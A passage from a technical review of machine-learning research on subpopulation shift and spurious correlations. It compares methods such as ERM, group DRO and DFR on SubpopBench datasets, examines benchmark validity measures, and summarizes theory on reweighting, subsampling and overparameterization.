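Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods. These include ERM, group DRO, JTT, Learning from Failure, CVaR DRO, DFR, several ways of balancing classes, and three methods meant to learn features that work equally well in every group. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings and reran the best one with three random seeds.

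They repeated this with group labels for both the training and validation sets, for the validation set only, and for neither. When the training set has no group labels, a method that needs groups uses the classes as groups instead.

Half of the 12 datasets consist of ordinary images. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, these include MetaShift, in which cats tend to appear indoors and dogs outdoors. NICO++ has 60 classes of objects, plants and animals in six contexts, such as grass, water or dim light. ImageNetBG tests classifiers on objects with swapped backgrounds, and Living17 tests them on animal subtypes missing from the training set.

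MultiNLI and CivilComments are the text datasets from the earlier suite. The other four are medical. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays, with race and gender as attributes. CXRMultisite combines the two so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one source and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. In MIMICNotes, the task is to predict from clinical notes whether a patient will die.

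### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues treat an input $x$ as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, such as the bird itself, and an attribute $a$, such as the background. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

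The first factor is the evidence from the bird, which stays the same between training and testing. The second is what the background adds, and the third is how common the class is. A model that learns the second or third factor from skewed training data will make mistakes when the proportions change. This gives four basic types of shift:

- In a *spurious correlation*, an attribute goes with one label more than with others in the training data but not in the test data.
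- In *attribute imbalance*, some attribute values are much rarer than others in training. Negation words in MultiNLI are an example.
- In *class imbalance*, some labels are much rarer than others.
- With *unseen attributes*, which the paper calls attribute generalization, the test data has attribute values that never occur with a given class in training.

Half of the datasets combine several types, and the other half have only one. To measure the strength of a spurious correlation, Yang and colleagues use normalized mutual information, which is 0 when attribute and label are independent and 1 when each determines the other:

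$$\frac{2I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between attribute $A$ and label $Y$, and $H$ is entropy. By this measure, the correlation between attribute and label is far stronger in Waterbirds, at 0.67, than in any other dataset in the collection. MetaShift and CXRMultisite are next at 0.13, followed by CelebA at 0.11, and no other dataset with attribute labels exceeds 0.04.

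The benchmark's main finding is that, without group labels, existing methods improve on ERM only for spurious correlations and class imbalance. They help little with attribute imbalance and tend to do worse than ERM on unseen attributes.

The setting explains part of this pattern. Without group labels, most of the methods can only balance classes, which does not correct for a rare attribute. ImageNetBG and Living17 have no attribute labels, and their classes are equal in size, so class reweighting has no effect and its scores are identical to ERM's.

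Attribute imbalance seems easier to address when group labels are available. With them, Group DRO beats ERM by 9.2 points on MultiNLI and 5.5 on MIMIC-CXR. The evidence that current methods fail on unseen attributes is stronger because it holds in all three settings, although two of the three datasets used to test this have no groups for group-based methods to use.

### DFR's gain on each dataset

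DFR has the highest average score in SubpopBench's comparison without group labels, at 66.2% against 59.9% for ERM. The table breaks this down by dataset and adds DFR's gain when group labels are available. For the last column, Yang and colleagues selected each method's model by worst-group accuracy on the test set, to find the best result the method could achieve.

| Dataset | Types of shift | ERM, no group labels | DFR, no group labels | Gain | Gain with group labels |
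|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7% | 75.8% | +34.1 | +21.5 |
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1% | 89.0% | +19.9 | +21.9 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 73.7% | +16.1 | +27.8 |
| NICO++ | Attribute and class imbalance, unseen attributes | 35.0% | 38.0% | +3.0 | −13.9 |
| CivilComments | Attribute and class imbalance | 63.2% | 64.4% | +1.2 | +5.9 |
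| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1% | 81.4% | −0.7 | +2.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 67.1% | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| ImageNetBG | Unseen attributes | 76.8% | 74.4% | −2.4 | −2.5 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 63.8% | −2.6 | +1.7 |

Without group labels, DFR's mean gain over ERM across these nine datasets is 7.5 points, but the median is 1.2. CheXpert, Waterbirds and CelebA account for more than 90% of DFR's lead in the benchmark's overall average. Someone who had tested DFR only on Waterbirds and CelebA would expect a gain of 16 to 20 points on a new dataset, but the gain is far smaller on six of the other seven.

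The table leaves out Living17, MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite because SubpopBench's summary doesn't seem to use worst-group accuracy for them. On Living17, the summary puts DFR 1.4 points behind ERM, but its figures match the average accuracies in the detailed results. With group labels, ERM's worst-group accuracy in the detailed results is 18.7% on MIMICNotes and 0.0% on CXRMultisite, while the summary gives 83.1% and 50.1%. The overall averages therefore mix different measures, and small differences between them mean little.

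The largest gain in the table is on CheXpert, which has practically no spurious correlation. The normalized mutual information between the label and the patient's race and gender is below 0.001. However, one class makes up about 90% of the X-rays, and resampling by class reaches 74.3%, within two points of DFR. DFR's gain on CheXpert therefore comes mostly from correcting class imbalance and should not count as evidence that the method removes reliance on a misleading cue.

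MetaShift is the reverse case, with a spurious correlation about as strong as CelebA's but classes of nearly equal size. ERM scores 82.1% on it, DFR does slightly worse, and the best method gains only 3.0 points. This suggests that the correlation in CelebA lowers accuracy in large part because blond hair is also rare. But MetaShift's smallest group makes up 8.6% of its training set, while blond men make up only 0.9% of CelebA's, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the correlation from the effect of the group's rarity.

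Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps explain where DFR works. They split each network into its feature layers and its last layer and trained each part either normally or with balanced data. The figures are average changes in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

| Part trained with balancing | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
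| Feature layers | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Balancing the last layer, which is roughly what DFR does, helps with two of the four types of shift and does nothing for the others. Kirichenko and colleagues showed on Waterbirds that a network trained with ERM already recognizes the birds and needs only a new last layer. The SubpopBench results limit that claim to particular kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues also say that better features bring notable gains under attribute imbalance, but the average gain of 1.1 points is weak support for that.

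### Worst-group accuracy and precision

A method can raise worst-group accuracy by predicting a rare class more often, but this also produces more false alarms. These are captured by *precision*, the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it. Across a range of datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower precision on their worst class, which they call a fundamental trade-off.

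The two standard image datasets differ on this point. The scores below are for models trained and selected with group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: lowest precision | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: lowest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 60.7% | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 70.9% | 89.0% | 61.5% |
| DFR | 91.0% | 77.5% | 90.4% | 63.2% |

On CelebA, about 37% of the people the DFR model classifies as blond are not blond, compared with 24% for ERM. On Waterbirds, DFR improves both worst-group accuracy and lowest precision. Across all 19 methods in SubpopBench's detailed tables, the correlation between these two measures is −0.58 on CelebA and +0.79 on Waterbirds.

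The likely reason is that a model can do better on blond men by predicting "blond" more often, but this also produces many false positives because 87% of CelebA's test images show people who aren't blond. On Waterbirds, where ERM mistakes waterbirds for landbirds and landbirds for waterbirds, a classifier that relies less on the background makes fewer errors of both kinds.

The trade-off matters most on the medical data. In CheXpert, where the rarer class is X-rays with no finding, group DRO raises worst-group accuracy from 50.2% to 74.5%, but the lowest precision falls from 37.6% to 28.3%. Roughly 72% of the X-rays that the group DRO model labels as clear would have a finding. A developer who looked only at worst-group accuracy would choose this model, and checking for side effects only on Waterbirds would not reveal the drop in precision.

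### Do the benchmarks rank methods alike?

Bell and colleagues asked whether methods that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. They took the worst-group accuracies that SubpopBench reports with group labels and calculated Pearson's correlation coefficient for each pair of datasets. The coefficient is 1 if the scores on the two datasets rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

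They describe results on Waterbirds and CelebA as only mildly correlated, and results on Waterbirds and NICO++ as negatively correlated. For example, DFR is the best method on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++. They report similar disagreement on WILDS, an older collection of datasets with distribution shifts.

The correlation coefficients are about 0.38 for Waterbirds and CelebA and −0.15 for Waterbirds and NICO++, but 19 methods are too few to estimate them precisely. The approximate 95% intervals are −0.09 to 0.71 and −0.57 to 0.33, respectively, so Waterbirds and CelebA could agree fairly well or not at all. The WILDS evidence is weaker still, because Yang and colleagues count only four methods in that comparison. With four methods, even a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from about −0.45 to 0.998.

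A single method can also change these two correlations substantially. The next table gives them with and without one method, first for the scores that Bell and colleagues used and then for SubpopBench's scores without group labels, which cover 17 methods. MMD, which tries to make features alike across groups, had a worst-group accuracy of only 24.4% on CelebA.

| Datasets | Group labels | All methods | Without one method |
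|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and CelebA | Yes | 0.38 | 0.70 (without MMD) |
| Waterbirds and NICO++ | Yes | −0.15 | 0.18 (without DFR) |
| Waterbirds and CelebA | No | 0.30 | 0.02 (without DFR) |
| Waterbirds and NICO++ | No | 0.39 | −0.12 (without DFR) |

In both settings, the sign of the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ depends on DFR, and including it makes the correlation positive in one setting and negative in the other. In the third row, without group labels or DFR, a method's score on Waterbirds gives no indication of its score on CelebA, the other standard benchmark. But most of the methods in that row are within a few points of each other on Waterbirds, and random variation between runs lowers any correlation. So the published scores don't appear to show either that rankings carry over from one dataset to the other or that they conflict.

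### The smallest groups in NICO++

DFR's fall from first to second-worst depends on whether group labels are available. With them, DFR scores 23.7% on NICO++. Without them, it scores 38.0%, the highest of all 17 methods.

Part of the explanation is that NICO++ is a very noisy benchmark for worst-group accuracy. Its 60 classes and six contexts make 360 groups, each with at most 50 test images. If a model's true accuracy on a group of 50 is 40%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 6.9 points. The reported score is the minimum over hundreds of these measurements, so it tends to come from a group that scored low by chance.

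Some groups must be much smaller than 50. Classifier retraining (CRT) scored exactly 33.3% in all three runs without group labels, and no whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives 33.3%. Bell and colleagues reran the benchmark and got 33.33% for group DRO, 35.56% for resampling and 37.78% for focal loss, which puts more weight on hard examples. These match the averages of three runs in which none, one or two scored 40% and the rest scored 33.3%. If that is how the scores arose, focal loss ranks first on NICO++ because one more run scored 40%.

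ERM's results show how unstable NICO++ is as a benchmark. In a separate comparison of pretrained networks, Yang and colleagues report 25.0% for an ERM-trained ResNet-50 when they selected the model with group labels and 40.0% when they selected it without them. ERM doesn't use group labels in training, so the method was the same in both cases.

Noise is not the only cause, however. With group labels, DFR's *average* accuracy on NICO++, measured over more than 17,000 images, is also low, at 75.6% against 84.5% for ERM. DFR probably had too few images to fit a last layer for 60 classes, because the validation set has at most 25 images per group and balancing cuts every group to the size of the smallest. Without group labels, DFR balances the classes instead and can keep more of the images. A shortage like this could not have shown up on Waterbirds, which has two classes and 133 validation images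 in its smallest group.

The correlation would also be low if the scores on one of the two benchmarks were bunched together. Bell and colleagues ruled out this explanation because the standard deviation across methods is about as large on NICO++ (5.8 points) as on Waterbirds (6.2). But DFR and one other last-layer method account for much of the spread on NICO++. Without them, the standard deviation on NICO++ is only 3.1 points and the correlation with Waterbirds becomes +0.33.

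Their reruns also differ from the SubpopBench scores they used in their example. They used the same code library but selected models on the validation set, and LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of images, replaced DFR as the best method on Waterbirds. Group DRO scored 84.8% on Waterbirds in their runs and 78.6% in SubpopBench. On MetaShift, it scored 75.9% in their runs and 85.6% in SubpopBench. These differences of six to ten points, for the same method on the same data, are as large as many of the differences between methods.

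### Three tests for a benchmark

If benchmarks disagree, a researcher needs some way to tell which to trust. Bell and colleagues propose three requirements:

1. *ERM failure*: an ordinary model should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracies across groups.
2. *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
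3. *Convergent validity*: a benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that test something similar.

The third test requires a measure of how similar two benchmarks are. Bell and colleagues want one that reflects how often the attribute and label occur together, how easily a model can learn the attribute, and how hard the label is to learn without it. Mutual information depends only on the first of these. Replacing every Waterbirds background with random noise would leave mutual information unchanged, even though a classifier could no longer use the background.

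Their statistic $K$ compares two models on the worst group of the test set:

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

$M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained with ERM. $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size, so the spurious correlation is less useful in training. The fraction compares the probabilities the two models assign to the correct labels. If the ERM model assigns a probability of 0.20 to the correct label of a waterbird on land and the reweighted model assigns 0.75, the logarithm of the ratio is $\log(0.75/0.20)\approx 1.32$, which happens to match the value reported for Waterbirds. A value near zero means that reweighting makes little difference.

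Bell and colleagues checked $K$ on altered versions of the datasets. $K$ rose when they strengthened the spurious correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA. In Waterbirds, it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds and rose when they added noise to the birds. Using a model trained by group DRO instead of the reweighted model gave almost the same values of $K$ (correlation 0.97). $K$ was worse at detecting the spurious correlation when attribute labels were wrong.

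They also built two new datasets as checks. Citybirds copies Waterbirds, including its group sizes, but uses urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants has the same group sizes too, but its attribute is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe, which a simple classifier could not tell from a pretrained network's features. As intended, Citybirds has the same $K$ as Waterbirds, and Animals vs. Plants has a much lower $K$.

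The table lists the results. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose color correlates with the label. The convergent validity score measures how much a benchmark's correlation with other benchmarks drops for each unit of difference in $K$, so a higher score is better.

| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
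| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Waterbirds and CelebA pass all three tests: an ERM model fails on them, methods get different scores, and they agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones. Waterbirds also ties for the highest convergent validity score. These results favor the standard pair, but the two benchmarks are limited guides to how methods perform on other kinds of data. Bell and colleagues still firmly advise against using CelebA because of its binary gender label.

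ImageNetBG fails every test, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these results.

The verdict on MultiNLI is doubtful because it relies on comparing $K$ across different types of network. The image models are ResNet-50s and the text models are BERT, a pretrained language network. Bell and colleagues say in a footnote that $K$ can't be compared across network types, and they leave CivilComments out of a later experiment for this reason. Yet MultiNLI's convergent validity score compares it with the image benchmarks as well. Restricting the comparison to text would have left only CivilComments. MultiNLI is also where group DRO's advantage over simple balancing has been most reliable, so excluding it removes some of the best evidence for group DRO.

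Citybirds has the same birds and group sizes as Waterbirds, so the two datasets should rank methods similarly whether or not either ranking is useful elsewhere. Including both adds a pair with no difference in $K$ and presumably high agreement, which raises the convergent validity of each.

$K$ may also reflect class imbalance, not only spurious correlation, because weighting by group size corrects class imbalance too. This probably explains why CheXpert's $K$ is about the same as that of Waterbirds, although race and gender are almost unrelated to CheXpert's label. Class imbalance seems to explain little of the value for Waterbirds, however. Animals vs. Plants has the same imbalance and an attribute that the network can't easily use, and its $K$ is only 0.22. Class imbalance could explain much more where one class is nine times as large as the other.

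### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues advise anyone with a new dataset to calculate $K$ for it, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that did best there. To test this advice, they treated each of eight image datasets in turn as the new one. One was Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, grouped by region.

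They compared this rule with two simpler ones. The first picks the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which is always group DRO. The second averages over only the valid benchmarks and always picks resampling. The table shows the worst-group accuracy that each rule would have achieved.

| New dataset | Best average, all benchmarks | Best average, valid benchmarks | Best on closest benchmark | Closest benchmark |
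|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% | CheXpert |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% | Citybirds |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% | Waterbirds |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% | Waterbirds |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% | Colored MNIST |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% | MetaShift |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% | Citybirds |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% | NICO++ |
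| Mean | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% | |

By the paper's count, matching each dataset to its closest benchmark by $K$ gives the best result on five of the eight datasets, including a tie on NICO++. On the other four, it beats the next-best rule by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.1 points. The largest margin is on Waterbirds, where the "similar" benchmark is the copy made from Waterbirds. On MetaShift, the rule loses by 7.7 points. Averaged over all eight datasets, always using resampling does slightly better than matching by $K$.

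This test is small, and the order of the means depends on MetaShift. Without that dataset, matching by $K$ would be half a point ahead of resampling. Neither result supports a strong recommendation. Matching problems to benchmarks still makes sense, because the DFR results show that a user whose data resembled MultiNLI would gain nothing from a method chosen for its score on Waterbirds. But one number may be too crude to measure the resemblance. CheXpert and Waterbirds have nearly the same $K$, yet the table of shift types suggests that their problems are quite different.

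Matching by $K$ also faces a practical obstacle, because calculating $K$ requires group labels for the training data and the worst test group. Someone with these labels could try several methods directly on their own data. Matching by $K$ would take less computing, since it needs only two trained models, but it would require just as much labeling.

Based on these reruns, simple data balancing looks like a reasonable first choice for a user who has group labels but doesn't know which benchmark their problem resembles. Bell and colleagues looked for methods with a high median score across benchmarks and little variation, and named CRT, reweighting, resampling and group DRO, three of which balance the data in some way. Reweighting and CRT also lead SubpopBench's averages with group labels, at 70.8% and 70.4%, while DFR is eighth at 67.8%, though these averages include the three datasets with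 other measures.

### Wider comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers that propose new methods often test on datasets beyond the original four. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) includes CheXpert and gives every group-robustness method the same half of its validation set, which makes the comparison fairer. The paper's new method, which uses no group labels, is competitive with DFR overall and beats it on MultiNLI, where SubpopBench also found DFR weak.

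Another approach is to report how much a method's score varies across related datasets. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) introduces a method called SupER and reports the standard deviation of its worst-group accuracy: 2.7 points over six versions of Spawrious, a benchmark built to control the strength of spurious correlations, and 3.7 points over four versions of MetaShift. Both figures are lower than those of the methods it was compared with. Low variation is useful to someone with unfamiliar data. However, the versions of each benchmark differ mainly in how hard the correlation is to overcome, so the results are evidence of stability under one type of shift, not across the four that SubpopBench distinguishes.

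*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tests on Waterbirds, CelebA, two sets of handwritten digits and ISIC, a collection of skin images with artifacts from the way they were taken. Some earlier methods had no published scores on ISIC and one of the digit sets, so the researchers ran those methods themselves, with the same tuning budget as their own. This makes the comparison on these less familiar datasets fairer than one that relies on copied scores.

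Delzer and Bender compared five existing methods on small synthetic and real datasets. Methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR, and CFKD was the most consistent. Group DRO and DFR are near the top on both Waterbirds and CelebA in SubpopBench's or the original results. But the smallest training group has 56 images in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA, compared with eight in Delzer and Bender's study.

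## What theory says a group-based correction can cover

Minimizing the worst group's loss protects a model against only some changes in the data, and a short proof shows exactly which ones. It is harder to determine whether training can achieve a low worst-group loss on new images, and most proofs about this apply only to linear models.

### Mixtures of the named groups

Let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples in group $g$, and let $R_g(\theta)$ be the model's expected loss on that group. Sagawa and colleagues designed group DRO for every test distribution that is a mixture $Q=\sum_g q_gP_g$, where the shares $q_g$ are at least zero and sum to 1. The proof of the guarantee takes one line:

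$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)\ \le\ \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

When only the proportions of the groups change, a model's average loss can't exceed its worst-group loss, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. For the same reason, its average accuracy can't fall below its worst-group accuracy. Both bounds hold for any model, but only if the images within each group follow the same distribution as before. For any distribution $Q$ that is not a mixture of the named groups, some loss function has a higher average under $Q$ than in every group, so extending the guarantee to $Q$ requires further assumptions.

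Waterbirds offers a simple example, because its waterbird class contains both gulls and ducks. Suppose that 90% of the waterbirds on land are gulls, which a classifier gets right 95% of the time, and 10% are ducks, which it gets right 50% of the time. Its accuracy on the group is

$$0.9(0.95)+0.1(0.50)=90.5\%$$

If gulls and ducks later become equally common, accuracy falls to 72.5% even though each group's share of the data stays the same, so someone monitoring only the group proportions would miss the drop.

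Finer groups cover more kinds of shift but leave fewer examples in each. Making gulls and ducks separate groups would restore the guarantee, but the worst-group accuracy would then be 50%. Group DRO would also have only five or six ducks on land to train on, since the entire waterbirds-on-land group has 56 images.

Jo and colleagues (2025) instead let the distribution within each group change by a limited amount. Their method prepares for every mixture of distributions $Q_g$ that satisfy

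$$W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le \epsilon_g,\qquad \epsilon_g=\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

Roughly, this means that $P_g$ can be turned into $Q_g$ by moving each example's features by at most $\epsilon_g$, without changing its label. Smaller groups have larger limits, and the limit for waterbirds on land is about eight times that for landbirds on land. Jo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the worst loss over this larger set, and they minimize the bound by shifting each training example's features in a direction that increases the loss. The bound covers a change from gulls to ducks only if the network gives them similar enough features, which a user can't be sure of in advance.

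### Why reweighting needs regularization

The guarantee concerns a group's true loss, but training lowers the loss on training images. Sagawa and colleagues trained a group DRO model on Waterbirds with a strong L2 penalty. Its training accuracy was 15.4 points higher than its test accuracy in the smallest group and 1.0 point higher in the largest.

Without strong regularization, the training loss may not distinguish between the methods. If a network has zero loss on every training example, its average and worst-group losses are both zero, so it is optimal for ERM, reweighting and group DRO. Many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, and the training procedure determines which one the network reaches.

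Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that for linear models with more parameters than examples, the weights don't affect the end result. With squared loss, each training step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\sum_i q_{i,t}\,x_i\,(\theta_t^\top x_i-y_i)$$

where $q_{i,t}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$. Every step adds some combination of the training inputs $x_i$. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one solution reachable in this way fits all the labels. The weights change the path to that solution but not the solution itself. When the researchers trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

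Similarly, a linear classifier trained with logistic loss converges to the *max-margin classifier*, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Giving an example more weight doesn't move it closer to the boundary.

Regularization changes this only if it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting its training data. For very wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that if a regularized model's training loss falls below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Early stopping can also help because it ends training before the methods converge.

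These proofs cover linear models and extremely wide, fully connected networks trained for an unlimited time. Their predictions hold only partly for ordinary networks. Among ResNet-50s that fitted every training image, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA, as the theory would suggest, but it outperformed ERM on Waterbirds.

Regularization can make ERM itself rely *more* on a spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyzed this for linear regression with an L2 penalty. A simplified version has one core feature, which equals the label, and one spurious feature. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is $\alpha$. With a penalty of strength $\tau$ and unlimited data, the model's weights are

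$$w_{\text{core}}=\frac{1+\tau-\alpha^2}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2},\qquad w_{\text{spu}}=\frac{\alpha\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2}$$

With no penalty, the spurious feature gets no weight. With $\tau=0.1$, it gets a weight of 0.03 if the correlation is 0.3 and 0.23 if the correlation is 0.9. This is because the penalty is smaller when the weight is spread over two similar features than when it is all on one.

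Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty with the lowest loss on data like the training set lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and rises with the penalty. Tuning for average performance therefore means accepting some reliance on the spurious feature. The proof is for linear regression, but it is consistent with a strong penalty harming ERM on Waterbirds.

### Larger models and memorization

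A model is *overparameterized* if it has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes with the groups reweighted to count equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training images had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, they fitted logistic regression to random combinations of a pretrained network's features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations, and models large enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

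In their simulations, two properties of the data caused this. One was the share of training examples in which the attribute matches the label. The other was how clear the spurious feature is compared with the core feature, measured by the ratio of their noise variances, $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}/\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$. Larger models did worse on the worst group only when both were high, and did better when the groups were equal in size.

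The proposed explanation is that training favors the solution that memorizes the fewest examples. In Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background has to memorize the 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds. If the bird were hard to recognize in 10% of the images, a model that relies on the bird would have to memorize about 480, so training would favor the background. Group subsampling leaves 224 images. The background is misleading in 112 of them, and the bird would be hard to recognize in about 22, so training would favor the bird instead.

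Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a version of this for linear max-margin classifiers. Such a classifier has the smallest possible weights that fit the data, and memorizing examples makes the weights larger. If $n$ is the number of training examples and $n_{\min}$ the number with a mismatched attribute, then

$$\lVert w_{\text{use spurious}}\rVert^2\le a+b\,n_{\min},\qquad \lVert w_{\text{use core}}\rVert^2\ge c\,n$$

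where $a$, $b$ and $c$ don't depend on the number of examples. When $n_{\min}$ is much smaller than $n$, the spurious solution has smaller weights. Under their assumptions, the worst-group error is at least two thirds for a sufficiently overparameterized model, but below a quarter for a reweighted model that can't memorize.

The theorem applies only when the attribute matches the label in at least 99.95% of examples, compared with 95% in Waterbirds. The simulations showed the same pattern at 90%, so the strict threshold may be needed only for the proof.

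Subsampling also worked in practice on CelebA, where a large network trained on a group-balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, about ten points lower than that of the best reweighted network. The two networks had similar average errors. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a related 2023 proof by Chaudhuri and colleagues showing how discarding data can lower the worst-group error of max-margin classifiers when the data contain rare, extreme examples.

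### A toy model with three kinds of feature

Idrissi and colleagues use a small synthetic dataset to show why subsampling can succeed without regularization. Each input has a spurious feature, a core feature and 1,200 noise features:

$$x=(\gamma_{\text{spu}}x_{\text{spu}},\ \gamma_{\text{core}}x_{\text{core}},\ \gamma_{\text{noise}}x_{\text{noise}})$$

$$x_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(a_{\text{spu}},\sigma^2),\quad x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(a_{\text{core}},\sigma^2),\quad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

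The label and both attributes are each either −1 or +1. The core attribute $a_{\text{core}}$ always equals the label, while the spurious attribute $a_{\text{spu}}$ equals it in 90% of the training examples. The factors $\gamma$ are 4 for the spurious feature, 1 for the core feature and 20 for the noise, and a larger factor makes a feature faster to learn. The noise is independent of the label, but a model can use it to memorize individual examples.

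The core feature alone would classify nearly every example correctly, but ERM learns the spurious feature and uses noise to memorize the 10% of examples that the spurious feature gets wrong. It therefore fails on new examples from the rare groups. After group subsampling, the spurious feature matches the label only half the time, and the model learns the core feature instead. Reweighting also works at first, but worst-group accuracy falls if training continues.

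For linear models, the max-margin classifier explains the difference between reweighting and subsampling. Its boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it. Reweighting keeps all of these examples, whereas subsampling probably removes some and so moves the boundary. The proof by Zhai and colleagues assumes that every example keeps a positive weight, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from subsampling. For deep networks, the only evidence is experimental and comes from studies where group subsampling performed well under weak regularization.

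They also suggest that reweighting with early stopping is a form of subsampling, because a short run leaves many of the majority images undrawn. They estimate that their best reweighting run on CelebA drew only 44% of the majority images in three epochs. However, if an epoch draws as many images as the training set contains, their formula gives 44% of the non-blond images after one epoch and 83% after three. Reweighting therefore resembles subsampling less than they suggest, except in very short runs.

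### When the attribute matters for few examples

In the toy model, relying on the spurious feature gets 90% of the training examples right. The negation words in MultiNLI are much less useful, since few sentence pairs contain one. The next table shows how accurate the best possible guess is on each training set, with and without knowing the attribute.

| Training set | Best guess without the attribute | Best guess from the attribute alone | Smallest class |
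|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 95.0% | 23.2% |
| CelebA | 85.1% | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| MultiNLI | 33.4% | 38.1% | 33.3% |

Negation adds less than five points on MultiNLI, which fits Idrissi and colleagues' conjecture that balancing does about as much harm as good there. Negation points to the wrong label in only 3,513 pairs, and group subsampling discards nearly all of the data to correct for it. Reweighting has a similar effect when training lasts only a few epochs.

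The conjecture is plausible but unproven, and the share of affected examples may be only part of the reason. Group subsampling also discards about 95% of Waterbirds, with no apparent harm. A pretrained network may need fewer examples to tell birds apart than to recognize contradictions. Adding negation words to more MultiNLI pairs, without changing the task or the amount of data, would help distinguish between these explanations.

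### Conditions on how the data arose

Even with unlimited data, balancing can leave a model dependent on the wrong features. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, studied *joint balancing*, which makes the label $Y$ and the attribute $Z$ independent in the training data:

$$Q(X,Y,Z)=P(X,Y,Z)\,\frac{P(Y)P(Z)}{P(Y,Z)}$$

Here $P$ is the original distribution and $X$ is the input. They proved that the best model for the balanced data performs equally well however the correlation between label and attribute changes, provided that two conditions hold:

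- Among examples with the same attribute value, the non-core part of the input is independent of the label and the core features.
- Among examples with the same label, the core features are independent of the attribute.

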